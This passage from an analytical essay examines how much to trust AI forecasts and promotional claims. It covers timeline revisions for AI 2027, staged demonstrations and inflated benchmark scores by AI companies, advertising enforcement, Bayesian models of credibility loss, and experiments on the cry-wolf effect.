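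Forecasters with less to sell can also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts what time horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026, at an 80 per cent success rate. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress the experts had expected by December had happened by May.

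### How a revised date became a retreat

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, speeds up its own development and becomes superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In one of the scenario's endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

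The following January, newspapers reported that the authors had changed their minds. The Irish Examiner, which carried the Guardian's story under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, wrote that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The business magazine Inc, in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), wrote that he had predicted the world would end in April 2027 and that the authors were "going back on their predictions".

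The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that its forecasters had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Several newspapers had compared the old mode, the single most likely year, with a new figure based on medians. A median is the date by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, and it can be years later than the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, and 10 per cent in each of 2029 and 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the total passes 50 per cent only in 2030. A reporter who compared the two would see a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed. Some newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected AGI later.

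Still, the newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Kokotajlo said events seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Neither man had missed a date, whereas Musk's 2025 deadline was approaching when Gizmodo mocked him for moving it to 2026.

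According to Briefly's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Guardian's story also connected the revision to wider doubts, reporting that some people now questioned whether AGI was imminent and whether the term meant anything. However, slower progress than in *AI 2027* is still far from a stall. Kokotajlo's new median of 2030 matched the year he gave in November 2020, and his forecasts in 2018 had implied something like 2070.

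In April 2026 the authors brought their median dates for AGI forward again, by about a year and a half, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. By the middle of the year they estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if it continued at 75 per cent, an AI company would value its AI coders above its entire human engineering staff by mid-2027.

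## Staged demonstrations and test scores that did not hold up

A demonstration or test score is about an existing system, so outsiders with access to it can check the claim within days, whereas a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027 cannot be proved wrong before 2028. Claims based on demonstrations and scores usually go wrong because the audience sees one good performance, which the company may have picked from many or helped the system produce, and assumes that the system normally works that well.

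### The best of twenty attempts

Suppose an AI system completes a job on 15 per cent of attempts, and its makers film 20 attempts and publish the best one. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the makers have a 96 per cent chance of filming at least one success. A customer who tries the job once has only a 15 per cent chance of success.

A company whose system worked 90 per cent of the time would also be almost certain to get a good video, so the video barely helps viewers tell the two systems apart. One live attempt announced in advance would help much more, because the better system is six times as likely to succeed.

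Test scores can mislead in the same way. If a company tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be 3.7 points too high on average.

### Three promotional videos

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving through Californian streets while the man in the driver's seat kept his hands off the wheel. A caption said he was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself. Tesla did not mention that its staff had mapped the route in advance, that drivers had taken over during test runs, or that a car had hit a fence while trying to park. The New York Times reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot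 software, confirmed both under oath in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy. That would be a fair defence if Tesla had presented the video as a look at the future, but the caption described what the car was doing at the time.

Google's staff typed prompts and supplied still images to make a December 2023 video in which the company's Gemini model seemed to watch a live camera and chat aloud about a drawing of a duck and a coin trick. Google's blog post *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) describes the method. When shown only a picture of a fist, the model answered that a person was knocking on a door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after Chen combined three hand pictures and added a hint that it was a game. He gave the model two worked examples before testing it on a ball hidden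 under moving cups, and he admitted that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it.

Bloomberg pointed out the difference between the video and the method. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, replied that the video was "completely real", as Robison reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023). She said the prompts and answers were real and that Google had only shortened parts. Her reply addressed the answers, but many viewers had been impressed by an apparent live conversation that never took place. The National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, opened an inquiry, and Google unlisted the video in September 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

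In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. In one video Devin took on a real job from Upwork, a site for freelancers. The customer wanted detailed instructions for running existing AI models on an Amazon server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which did not mention the instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin also seemed to find and fix a mistake that people had missed, but Devin had written the file that contained it.

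Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, pointed this out in April. It took him about half an hour to do the job the customer had asked for, while Devin had spent many hours on a different one. The customer then published his own account of Devin's mistakes.

Cognition had also published a test score that was a much better guide to Devin's reliability than the video. It reported that Devin resolved 13.86 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, which was about three times the previous best. Devin later completed 3 of 20 tasks set by the research company Answer.AI and failed at 14, with 3 inconclusive. This 15 per cent success rate was close to Cognition's figure.

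### Robots with people behind them

At a Tesla event in Burbank in October 2024, humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks, played rock, paper, scissors and talked to guests. Elon Musk told the crowd that the robot would be able to babysit, mow lawns and do "whatever you can think of". He did not say that employees elsewhere were controlling many of the interactions, although at least one robot apparently told a guest that a human was assisting it. People familiar with the event told Bloomberg about the remote control, but said that the robots walked without it (*Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand, which left too little time to prepare the software. Tesla did not respond to Bloomberg.

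The investor Gene Munster said the robots had "fooled" him, but he applied almost no credibility discount after learning of the hidden help and still thought they gave a glimpse of the product's potential. Other viewers became more suspicious. In December 2025 an Optimus in Miami knocked over water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*, reported speculation that the gesture came from a remote operator taking off a headset. Musk had said two months earlier that AI alone controlled the robot in its kung fu displays. That may have been true, but after Burbank many people did not take his word for it.

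A robot video can mislead viewers even when it isn't faked. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, said that people draw more misleading conclusions from a humanoid's dance move than from the same move by a robot arm. A person who can dance can usually also carry a tray and climb stairs, and viewers may assume the same of a humanoid.

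In 2026 a small robotics software company called Qualia went further and posted a video of a robot that did not exist. In it, a sleek humanoid walked into a kitchen to wash dishes, and the caption promised models that work "on the floor, not in a demo". Google DeepMind had recently chosen Qualia for a European partnership programme, which made the video more believable. When viewers asked questions, the founder, Fabian Kerj, admitted that "the humanoid is not a real robot" and said that his company builds training software. Tangermann's *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot* reports that he added, "Got your attention tho." One Reddit user blamed Musk for starting the practice, since Tesla had introduced its robot in 2021 with an actor in a bodysuit.

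### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who runs the small company that makes the AI writing tool HyperWrite, released a language model called Reflection 70B. (His 2026 essay about AI reached a much larger audience.) He said he had made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. His method, "reflection tuning", was meant to teach the model to check its answer for mistakes before giving it. Shumer called the result "the world's top open-source model". According to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, he also said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark he tried.

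VentureBeat (2024) attributed the scores to Shumer. It later explained that it had no time or resources to run tests and that most companies had been honest so far. Other people could test the model because Shumer had published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Within two days, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model scored below the ordinary Llama model it was supposed to improve on.

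Shumer blamed a faulty upload, which he said had mixed the weights of several models. He gave a few testers access to a version on a private server. It did better, but Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model it was reaching. He then uploaded new weights, which also did much worse than the private version, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

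Some users suspected that the private server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a discussion that the user gileneo started on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one participant cited how the hosted model split up text and answered questions about its identity. Another blamed a broken connection that nobody could reproduce. Critics also found that Shumer had invested in Glaive, which supplied his training data, and had not mentioned it at the launch. On 10 September he apologised and said he "got ahead of" himself, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

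In early October, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published an explanation along with weights, training data and testing code. He had found a bug in the original code that inflated some of the scores. The figures below come from VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024).

| Benchmark | Subject | Score at launch (%) | Chaudhary's revised score (%) |
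|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9 | 90.94 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91 | 89.02 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 99.2 | 95.22 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13 | 87.63 |

The four-point drop on GSM8K meant about six times as many mistakes, as the model's error rate rose from 0.8 to 4.8 per cent. Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked hard to host the model, replied that at least four had changed.

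A bug in the testing code could explain why the launch scores were too high, but not why outsiders, using their own tests, found the published model worse than the one it came from. Chaudhary denied using Claude, though he could reproduce some of the odd answers. One sceptic noted that he had had a month to train a new model to give them. Nobody proved fraud, but Chaudhary admitted launching the model with "tall claims" and without proper testing, and Shumer conceded that it had not reached the reported scores.

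### Meta's special entry

During the Reflection dispute, the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan warned that companies could easily raise their scores on such benchmarks by training a model on reworded test questions. He recommended Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Seven months later, Meta did well there with a model that it did not release to the public.

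In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on the LMArena leaderboard. The ranked model was an "experimental chat version", which Meta had adjusted to suit conversation and did not offer for download. Meta disclosed this in small print. Users noticed that the leaderboard version gave longer answers, full of emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and it changed its rules. When LMArena tested the version people could download, it came 32nd. Meta replied that it often experimented with custom versions, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions.

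Researchers who studied the leaderboard later that month found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on it before the launch. If all 27 had been equally good, the best would still have scored about two standard deviations too high by luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 32nd place and second, most of which probably came from tuning the model to please voters.

Google used another kind of selection in December 2023, when it announced a record MMLU score for Gemini Ultra. It had let the model reason step by step with 32 examples, while most published scores came from tests with five. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that GPT-4 did better with five examples.

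### Lawsuits and regulators

Apple has paid far more over a promised AI product than any of these companies paid over a video. It promoted a much improved version of its voice assistant, Siri, with the iPhone 16 in 2024. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was then a "barely working prototype". According to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), the National Advertising Division objected to an "Available Now" banner above features that Apple released over the following six months, and Apple withdrew a demonstration video.

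In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action by American buyers. The improved Siri had still not appeared, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment* (2026). Apple said the dispute was about "two additional features" and that it had introduced dozens of others. A judge gave preliminary approval in July, MacDailyNews (2026) reported. In November the lawyers expected to pay at least $61 for each phone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). That implies they expected claims for at most about 4.1 million phones, or one in nine of the 37 million eligible.

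American regulators have mostly pursued smaller companies. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the commission and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when in fact contractors in the Philippines were making them by hand.

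The best-known AI cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concerned ordinary advertising rather than staged videos. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after selling a "robot lawyer" that it had never tested against a human lawyer. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC cited a test in which it was right 53 per cent of the time.

In July 2026 the FTC turned to a different problem, proposing a policy on developers who secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), the only real enforcement case among the policy's examples involved an older kind of deception, a company's misleading claims that its conversational AI could replace human staff.

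In *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, Elsayed (2026) uses the term "AI washing" for exaggerated or false claims about AI, including services sold as fully autonomous when people do part of the work. She argues that the practice brings short-term gains but erodes trust in genuine AI products. She bases this argument on an analogy with false environmental claims and does not measure whether trust fell.

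### Which abilities were real

Some of the abilities these companies exaggerated later became real. Tesla now carries passengers without a driver in several cities, about ten years after its video and with newer hardware. Gemini had given the answers in Google's video, and the ability to work from live video came later. In July 2026 Google showed a Gemini robotics model following its own progress on a live video feed, and developers could try it, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Programming agents improved even faster. Cognition's blog shows that it was still developing Devin in April 2026, and by then AI was writing much of the code at leading AI companies. Anyone who concluded from the Upwork video that AI would never do such work would have been wrong within about two years.

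The Optimus robots could walk, but Tesla was still struggling in 2026 to produce a version ready for sale. Meta's chat model existed, but the public could not download it. Qualia had no robot. Nobody has shown that Reflection 70B was better than the free model Shumer started from.

Yet OpenAI had more success with the idea behind Reflection. On 12 September 2024, two days after Shumer's apology, it released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem and correct itself before answering. OpenAI used a different training method from Reflection's, and o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming.

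## How far a missed promise should lower belief

The failure of Reflection 70B gave people a good reason to trust Matt Shumer's next announcement less, and OpenAI's success with o1 didn't change that. A small probability model, with numbers invented for illustration, can show how far belief should fall after a false claim and where the fall should stop.

### One false claim, then another

Suppose a company has a 0.3 chance of making a real gain in any quarter, such as a model that can do a new kind of task. This is the base rate, the chance of a gain before considering any announcement. Listeners can't see the gain, only whether the company announces one. Careful and promotional companies both announce 90 per cent of their real gains. In quarters without a real gain, a careful company still announces one 10 per cent of the time, and a promotional company does so 70 per cent of the time. A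 listener initially believes there is a 0.7 chance that the company is careful.

If there is no gain, the chance of an announcement is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.28. If there is one, the chance is 0.9. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how likely it was to produce the announcement, so the listener's belief in an announced gain should be

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.28) = 0.58.

Then someone tests for the gain and doesn't find it. A promotional company is seven times as likely as a careful one to announce a gain it doesn't have, so the odds that this company is careful fall from 7:3 to 1:3. The listener can repeat the calculation with the new odds to work out how much to believe the next announcement.

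| Record of the company | Chance that it is careful | Belief in its next announced gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| One false claim | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Two false claims | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Listener is certain it is promotional | 0 | 0.355 |

The first false claim costs the company 17 points of belief and the second costs 5. All later ones together cost less than one.

In this model, true announcements don't restore a company's credibility, because both kinds of company announce real gains equally often. They differ in how often they stay quiet when they have no gain to announce. Each time the listener learns that the company had no gain and announced none, the odds that it is careful triple, so two such occasions more than make up for one false claim. In practice, listeners rarely learn of these occasions, because nobody reports that a company had nothing to announce.

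### Why the discount stops at the base rate

Even a listener who is certain that the company is promotional should, after an announcement, put the probability of a real gain slightly above the base rate of 0.3, because the company is still somewhat likelier to announce a gain when it has one. If it announced gains 90 per cent of the time whether or not it had them, its announcements would carry no information and belief would stay at exactly 0.3. The credibility discount can therefore return listeners to what they would have believed without the announcement, but no lower, because distrust of boosters is not evidence of a stall.

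Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, reach a similar result for political sources. In their model, a completely biased source's claims depend only on which side the source favours, so they should not change a listener's belief. They imagine a politician who has defended several of his party's disastrous policies. If the party then passes a successful one, he will praise that too, and anyone who has learned to believe the opposite of whatever he says will be wrong. Likewise, an AI booster who always announces progress will also announce it when it is real.

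The same reasoning applies to critics. If a critic would forecast a stall whatever happened, the forecast is no evidence of one, and a booster's false claim doesn't change that. A critic who said beforehand that a particular claim would fail deserves some credit for judging such claims, but much less for forecasting the whole technology. In Young and de‐Wit's model, a claim is more persuasive when it goes against the source's leaning. A booster's admission that progress had slowed would therefore be better evidence of a stall than a booster's broken promise.

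Belief should fall below the base rate if a source is more likely to announce a gain when it has none than when it has one. Imagine a company that announces only 60 per cent of its real gains, because it hides the rest from rivals, but announces one 90 per cent of the time when it has none, because its investors are getting nervous. If the base rate is 0.3, belief in its announced gain should be 0.22. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares two models, only one of which allows for such sources. In the model that doesn't, an unreliable source's reports have no connection with the truth. In the other, they can be evidence of the opposite, as when a used-car dealer recommends one car over another. A few false claims are not enough to justify treating an AI company like the dealer, because a company that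 announces gains indiscriminately will also make some. The listener would need to know that the company's announcements come mostly when its research is going badly.

Distrust can also lower the base rate, if the listener calculated it from boosters' claims. Someone who counted 12 announced gains in 40 quarters would get a rate of 0.3 per quarter. If four of those gains turn out to be false, the rate should fall to 0.2. In this case, distrust is a good reason to believe there was less past progress, but only to discount the gains that nobody can now confirm.

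### A missed date as evidence about the technology

A missed date is also evidence about the technology, whoever set the date. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a promised technology will never arrive. Let F be the chance that it arrives by the promised date, if it arrives at all. A technology that never arrives is certain to miss the date, and one that does arrive eventually has a chance of 1 − F of missing it. Once the date has passed, the chance that it will never arrive is

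0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − F)).

| Listener's earlier belief in the date (F) | Chance of "never" before the date | Chance of "never" after the miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

When a technology misses its promised date, the people who most believed the booster should change their minds the most. A critic who thought the date absurd learns almost nothing about the technology, because he expected it to miss that date even if it would arrive later.

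The credibility discount should also make each further miss less informative. After several of Musk's dates for self-driving cars had passed, a sensible listener would have given the next one a low F, so missing it would hardly have changed the listener's beliefs. If ten executives all miss the same date, each one's reputation suffers, but their misses are evidence of only one delay.

"Never" is a more extreme outcome than most stall forecasts predict, and it leaves out steady progress at a slower pace than the booster promised. Suppose a listener gives the booster's pace a probability of 0.3, slower but steady progress 0.5 and a stall 0.2. The chance of meeting the date is 0.9 at the booster's pace, 0.05 with slower progress and zero in a stall. After a miss, the three probabilities become 0.04, 0.67 and 0.28. Slower progress and a stall have both become more likely, but the ratio of stall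 to slower progress has barely moved, from 0.40 to 0.42, because a miss was likely in either case. A measurement that would differ between the two, such as whether METR's time horizon is still doubling at its usual rate, would be better for telling them apart.

Boosters can sometimes be reasonable when they postpone a date and sound more excited than before. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a search for a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter was never in the desk rises from 20 to 33 per cent, as the formula above gives when F is 0.5. But the chance that it is in the next drawer also rises, from 10 to 17 per cent, because only four drawers are left.

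The desk example depends on there being a last drawer. Suppose instead that a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a one-in-ten chance of arriving each year, with no final year. The chance that it arrives in the coming year starts at 8 per cent and falls to about 7 per cent after four years without it. Nobody knows of a last possible year for AGI, so a booster can't use the desk example to defend a date that keeps moving.

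### When one company's record counts against another

Whether exaggerated scores from Shumer's company should lower trust in Meta's depends on how likely it is that the same cause affects both. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that two companies are either both careful or both careless because they face the same pressures, and that otherwise one company's conduct is no evidence about the other's. A false claim by the first company lowers the chance that it is careful from 0.70 to 0.25. The chance that the second is careful falls half as far, to about 0.48, and belief in its next announced gain falls from 0.58 to 0.48.

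Missed promises in AI can easily have common causes, because companies raise money from the same investors, compete on the same benchmarks and repeat one another's forecasts. One company's missed promise should lower belief in another's claim by less if the fault was peculiar to the first company, as when a founder launches a model without testing it properly. The missed promise hardly matters if outsiders have checked the second company's claim, because nobody then has to take that company's word for it.

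One company's delay is also evidence about the technology its competitors are developing. If rare situations on the road delayed Waymo, they were likely to delay GM too, however honest GM was. After one company's delay, a listener can therefore reasonably doubt every company's dates while doubting only that company's honesty.

The same distinction helps people decide which of a company's other claims to doubt after one proves false. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which models how people delegate work to AI, treats a source's honesty and its ability as separate traits. If a company sincerely misjudged how long its engineering would take, people have reason to doubt its other dates but little reason to doubt its test results. If it faked a result, they should doubt both its dates and its results.

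Spillover may go further than this reasoning justifies. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) suggests that people may see AIs as a homogeneous group, and so take wrongdoing by one AI as evidence that all AIs are equally immoral. The paper is about moral judgements of AI systems, though, and people may be better at telling companies apart.

### Credibility as an investment

The model so far treats companies as careful or promotional by nature. Economists usually assume instead that a source chooses what to say, knowing how listeners will react. They call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an informed sender advises an uninformed receiver. As Morris (1997) summarises it, a sender who wants nearly the same outcome as the receiver may tell the truth, but one with very different aims can only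 "babble", sending messages that carry no information.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models repeated dealings between a sender and a receiver who is unsure of the sender's motives. The sender becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile sender may therefore tell the truth for a while, and the theory describes when such a sender benefits from exploiting that reputation with a lie. So a good record on small claims is weak evidence about a large one, such as a claim made just before a company raises money.

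Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a game of this kind. A receiver got 20 messages from one sender and learned after each whether it was true. The fifth message counted five times as much as each of the others. Twenty per cent of the senders were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong and had to lie in about half of their messages. After four true messages, a receiver who assumes that human senders lie at random would put the chance that the sender is a machine at 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴), or 80 per cent, and the chance that the fifth message is true at 90 per cent.

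Roughly 27 per cent of senders told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth. Receivers trusted them too much, and these senders did better than the other human senders. In theory, once a sender has lied, a rational receiver should ignore that sender's later claims and treat the two possible answers as equally likely. Equal odds are the base rate in this game, so even a proven enemy's claims don't lower a rational receiver's belief below the base rate.

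In Sobel's model, a single lie exposes a sender because the sender always knows the truth. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a missed date could be a lie or an honest mistake. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's theory to sources whose own information is unreliable, and found that opportunists could mislead a market repeatedly without ever being fully found out. This may help explain how boosters keep an audience after many missed dates, though it doesn't show that any of them is lying.

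Punishing missed promises can also make boosters vaguer. In a financial market experiment that the economist Marie Claire Villeval helped run, people with a reputation to protect replaced lies that others could detect with lies they could plausibly deny. An audience that punishes missed dates but forgives "may" and "could" will get more hedged promises. It would do better to treat an undated promise as almost no evidence.

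The other is that honest sources may keep good news to themselves. Morris gives the example of a competent scientist who sees something very surprising. Less competent scientists report surprises more often, so she may wait to report hers until she has built a reputation on more conservative findings. If careful companies in the model above announced only half of their real gains, a larger share of announcements would come from promotional companies, and belief in a gain announced by a company without a record would fall from 0.58 to 0.49.

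Ignoring a source for good is also hard when it is the only expert. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) observes that the saying "Fool me twice, shame on me" seems to recommend doing so, but both sides may gain by starting again. A source that expects this has less to fear from being caught. Listeners who can learn about an unreleased model only from its maker are in much the same position.

### The objection that nobody thinks like this

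Few people calculate odds when they read a press release, and many get them wrong when asked to. Of the 61 students whom Falk and colleagues first tested on the desk problem and a similar one about a late bus, none gave a correct set of numbers. Some insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk stayed at 80 per cent however many drawers were empty. Someone who reacted to missed dates this way would never learn from them. Others took off ten points for every empty drawer, which leaves 40 per cent after four when the right answer is 67. Reacting to missed dates like that would lead someone to give up too soon.

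These mistakes don't count against using the model as a standard, since we need a standard to call either reaction a mistake. The exact figures depend on invented inputs, but belief shouldn't fall below the base rate as long as the source is at least as likely to announce a gain when it has one as when it has none.

This kind of model describes people better than the desk problem suggests. Young and de‐Wit asked 145 people what someone should believe after hearing a biased or neutral source praise or criticise a government policy. They compared the answers with their model's predictions, which used each person's own ratings of the sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was always within about 0.10 of the prediction. The scenario was fictional, though, and people may be less even-handed about companies they already dislike.

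Collins and colleagues asked participants to rate how convincing a claim was, then told them who had made it and asked them to rate it again. When the source was unreliable, ratings fell by about 0.7 points out of 10 in one experiment and 1.7 in another. Participants may have mistakenly treated an unreliable source as evidence that the claim was false. But they may also have assumed at first that the claim came from someone reasonably trustworthy, and so rated it above what they would have believed without hearing it. In that case, some or all of the fall was a return to the base rate.

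## What experiments and surveys show about lost trust

The ideal listener finds out whether each claim was true and then adjusts their trust in the speaker. Psychologists and economists have studied how closely real people do this, mostly with weather warnings and guessing games. Very little of their research concerns AI, and the studies of real storms have produced conflicting results.

### A road-salting experiment

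LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, put American psychology students in charge of an imaginary road maintenance company. For each of 60 winter nights, students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If the roads were unsalted and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent (1,000 ÷ 5,000).

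Most of the students also got a recommendation from a computer program. The weather was the same for everyone, but in some groups the program recommended salt only at a higher chance of frost. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but leaves more frosts without a warning. The figures below come from LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, which describes the experiment in more detail.

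| Program recommends salt if the chance of frost is at least | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Money left if the student always obeyed | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
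| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the students' choices with those of a group that got no recommendations. A score of 1.00 means the program made no difference. The researchers recruited 388 students and analysed the results of 354, leaving out those who had salted every night or whose temperature estimates were far from everyone else's.

The program raised nine more false alarms with the 10 per cent threshold than with the best threshold. Students trusted the forecasts less, followed the program less and made costlier decisions. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports the researchers' view that this was the first controlled evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. They called the effect moderate and described false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" when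 people ignore warnings.

Cutting false alarms below the best level hardly helped. Among students who saw only recommendations, the 20 and 30 per cent threshold groups did not differ significantly in trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions. Trust in the 40 per cent group was as high as in any other. Yet that group's program missed 11 of the 18 frosts, and a student who always followed its advice would have ended with nothing. People may trust a source that rarely raises a false alarm even when its advice is bad for them. For the same reason, they may trust a critic who never predicts an advance in AI more than a booster who predicts too many.

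Telling students the probability of frost along with the recommendation worked much better. With the 20 per cent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of a student's decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance.

Even the group with the fewest false alarms got more of them than correct recommendations, so the experiment can't show what happens when a source that is usually right begins to fail. It does show that honest advice can be wrong most of the time. The program gave its best advice with the 20 per cent threshold, yet 64 per cent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. In an earlier version of the task, where the false-alarm rate was nearly as high, students followed the program for an average of only three nights before giving up on it.

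A similar defence doesn't excuse a booster who tells governments that AGI will arrive by 2027. If the chance is 20 per cent, governments may be right to prepare even though AGI probably won't arrive by then, but that is a reason to tell them the odds.

### Advice without the odds

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared odds and plain advice more directly. In their main study, 240 students at two American universities each played 100 rounds of a game. In each round, a student could either pay a fixed cost (25 tokens for half the students, 75 for the rest) or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed from round to round but averaged 50 per cent, so without a forecast, students did best by always paying if the cost was 25 tokens and never paying if it was 75.

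Bolton and Katok call this default choice the status quo action. They call the other choice the siren action because it makes sense only when a forecast for that round warrants it. Each student saw the chance of a loss, a recommendation, both or neither.

Recommendations were better at keeping students on the default when it was the right choice, and probabilities were better at getting them to leave it. Plain recommendations to leave the default were the most prone to the cry-wolf effect, probably because they sounded certain and often turned out wrong. Students who saw both kinds of forecast got most of the benefit of each. In a second study, the researchers explained how they had worked out the recommendations, but found little evidence that this could replace stating the odds.

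A claim that AI will soon transform work is also advice to depart from the default, since most people plan as if next year will resemble this one. This evidence suggests that a flat promise of AGI by a certain year would lose its audience faster than a forecast with a probability attached. But the students saw the result of every round within a session of about 45 minutes, while an audience for AI forecasts may wait years for a single result.

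### Tornadoes and hurricanes

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. If false alarms make people ignore warnings, the effect should be visible here, and some researchers have found it. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent, other things being equal. Deaths are a more reliable measure than people's accounts of what they would do, but they don't show whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

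In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) linked false alarms to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond to future warnings. Tornadoes that came without a warning also lowered trust, so forecasters can't protect their reputation simply by warning less often.

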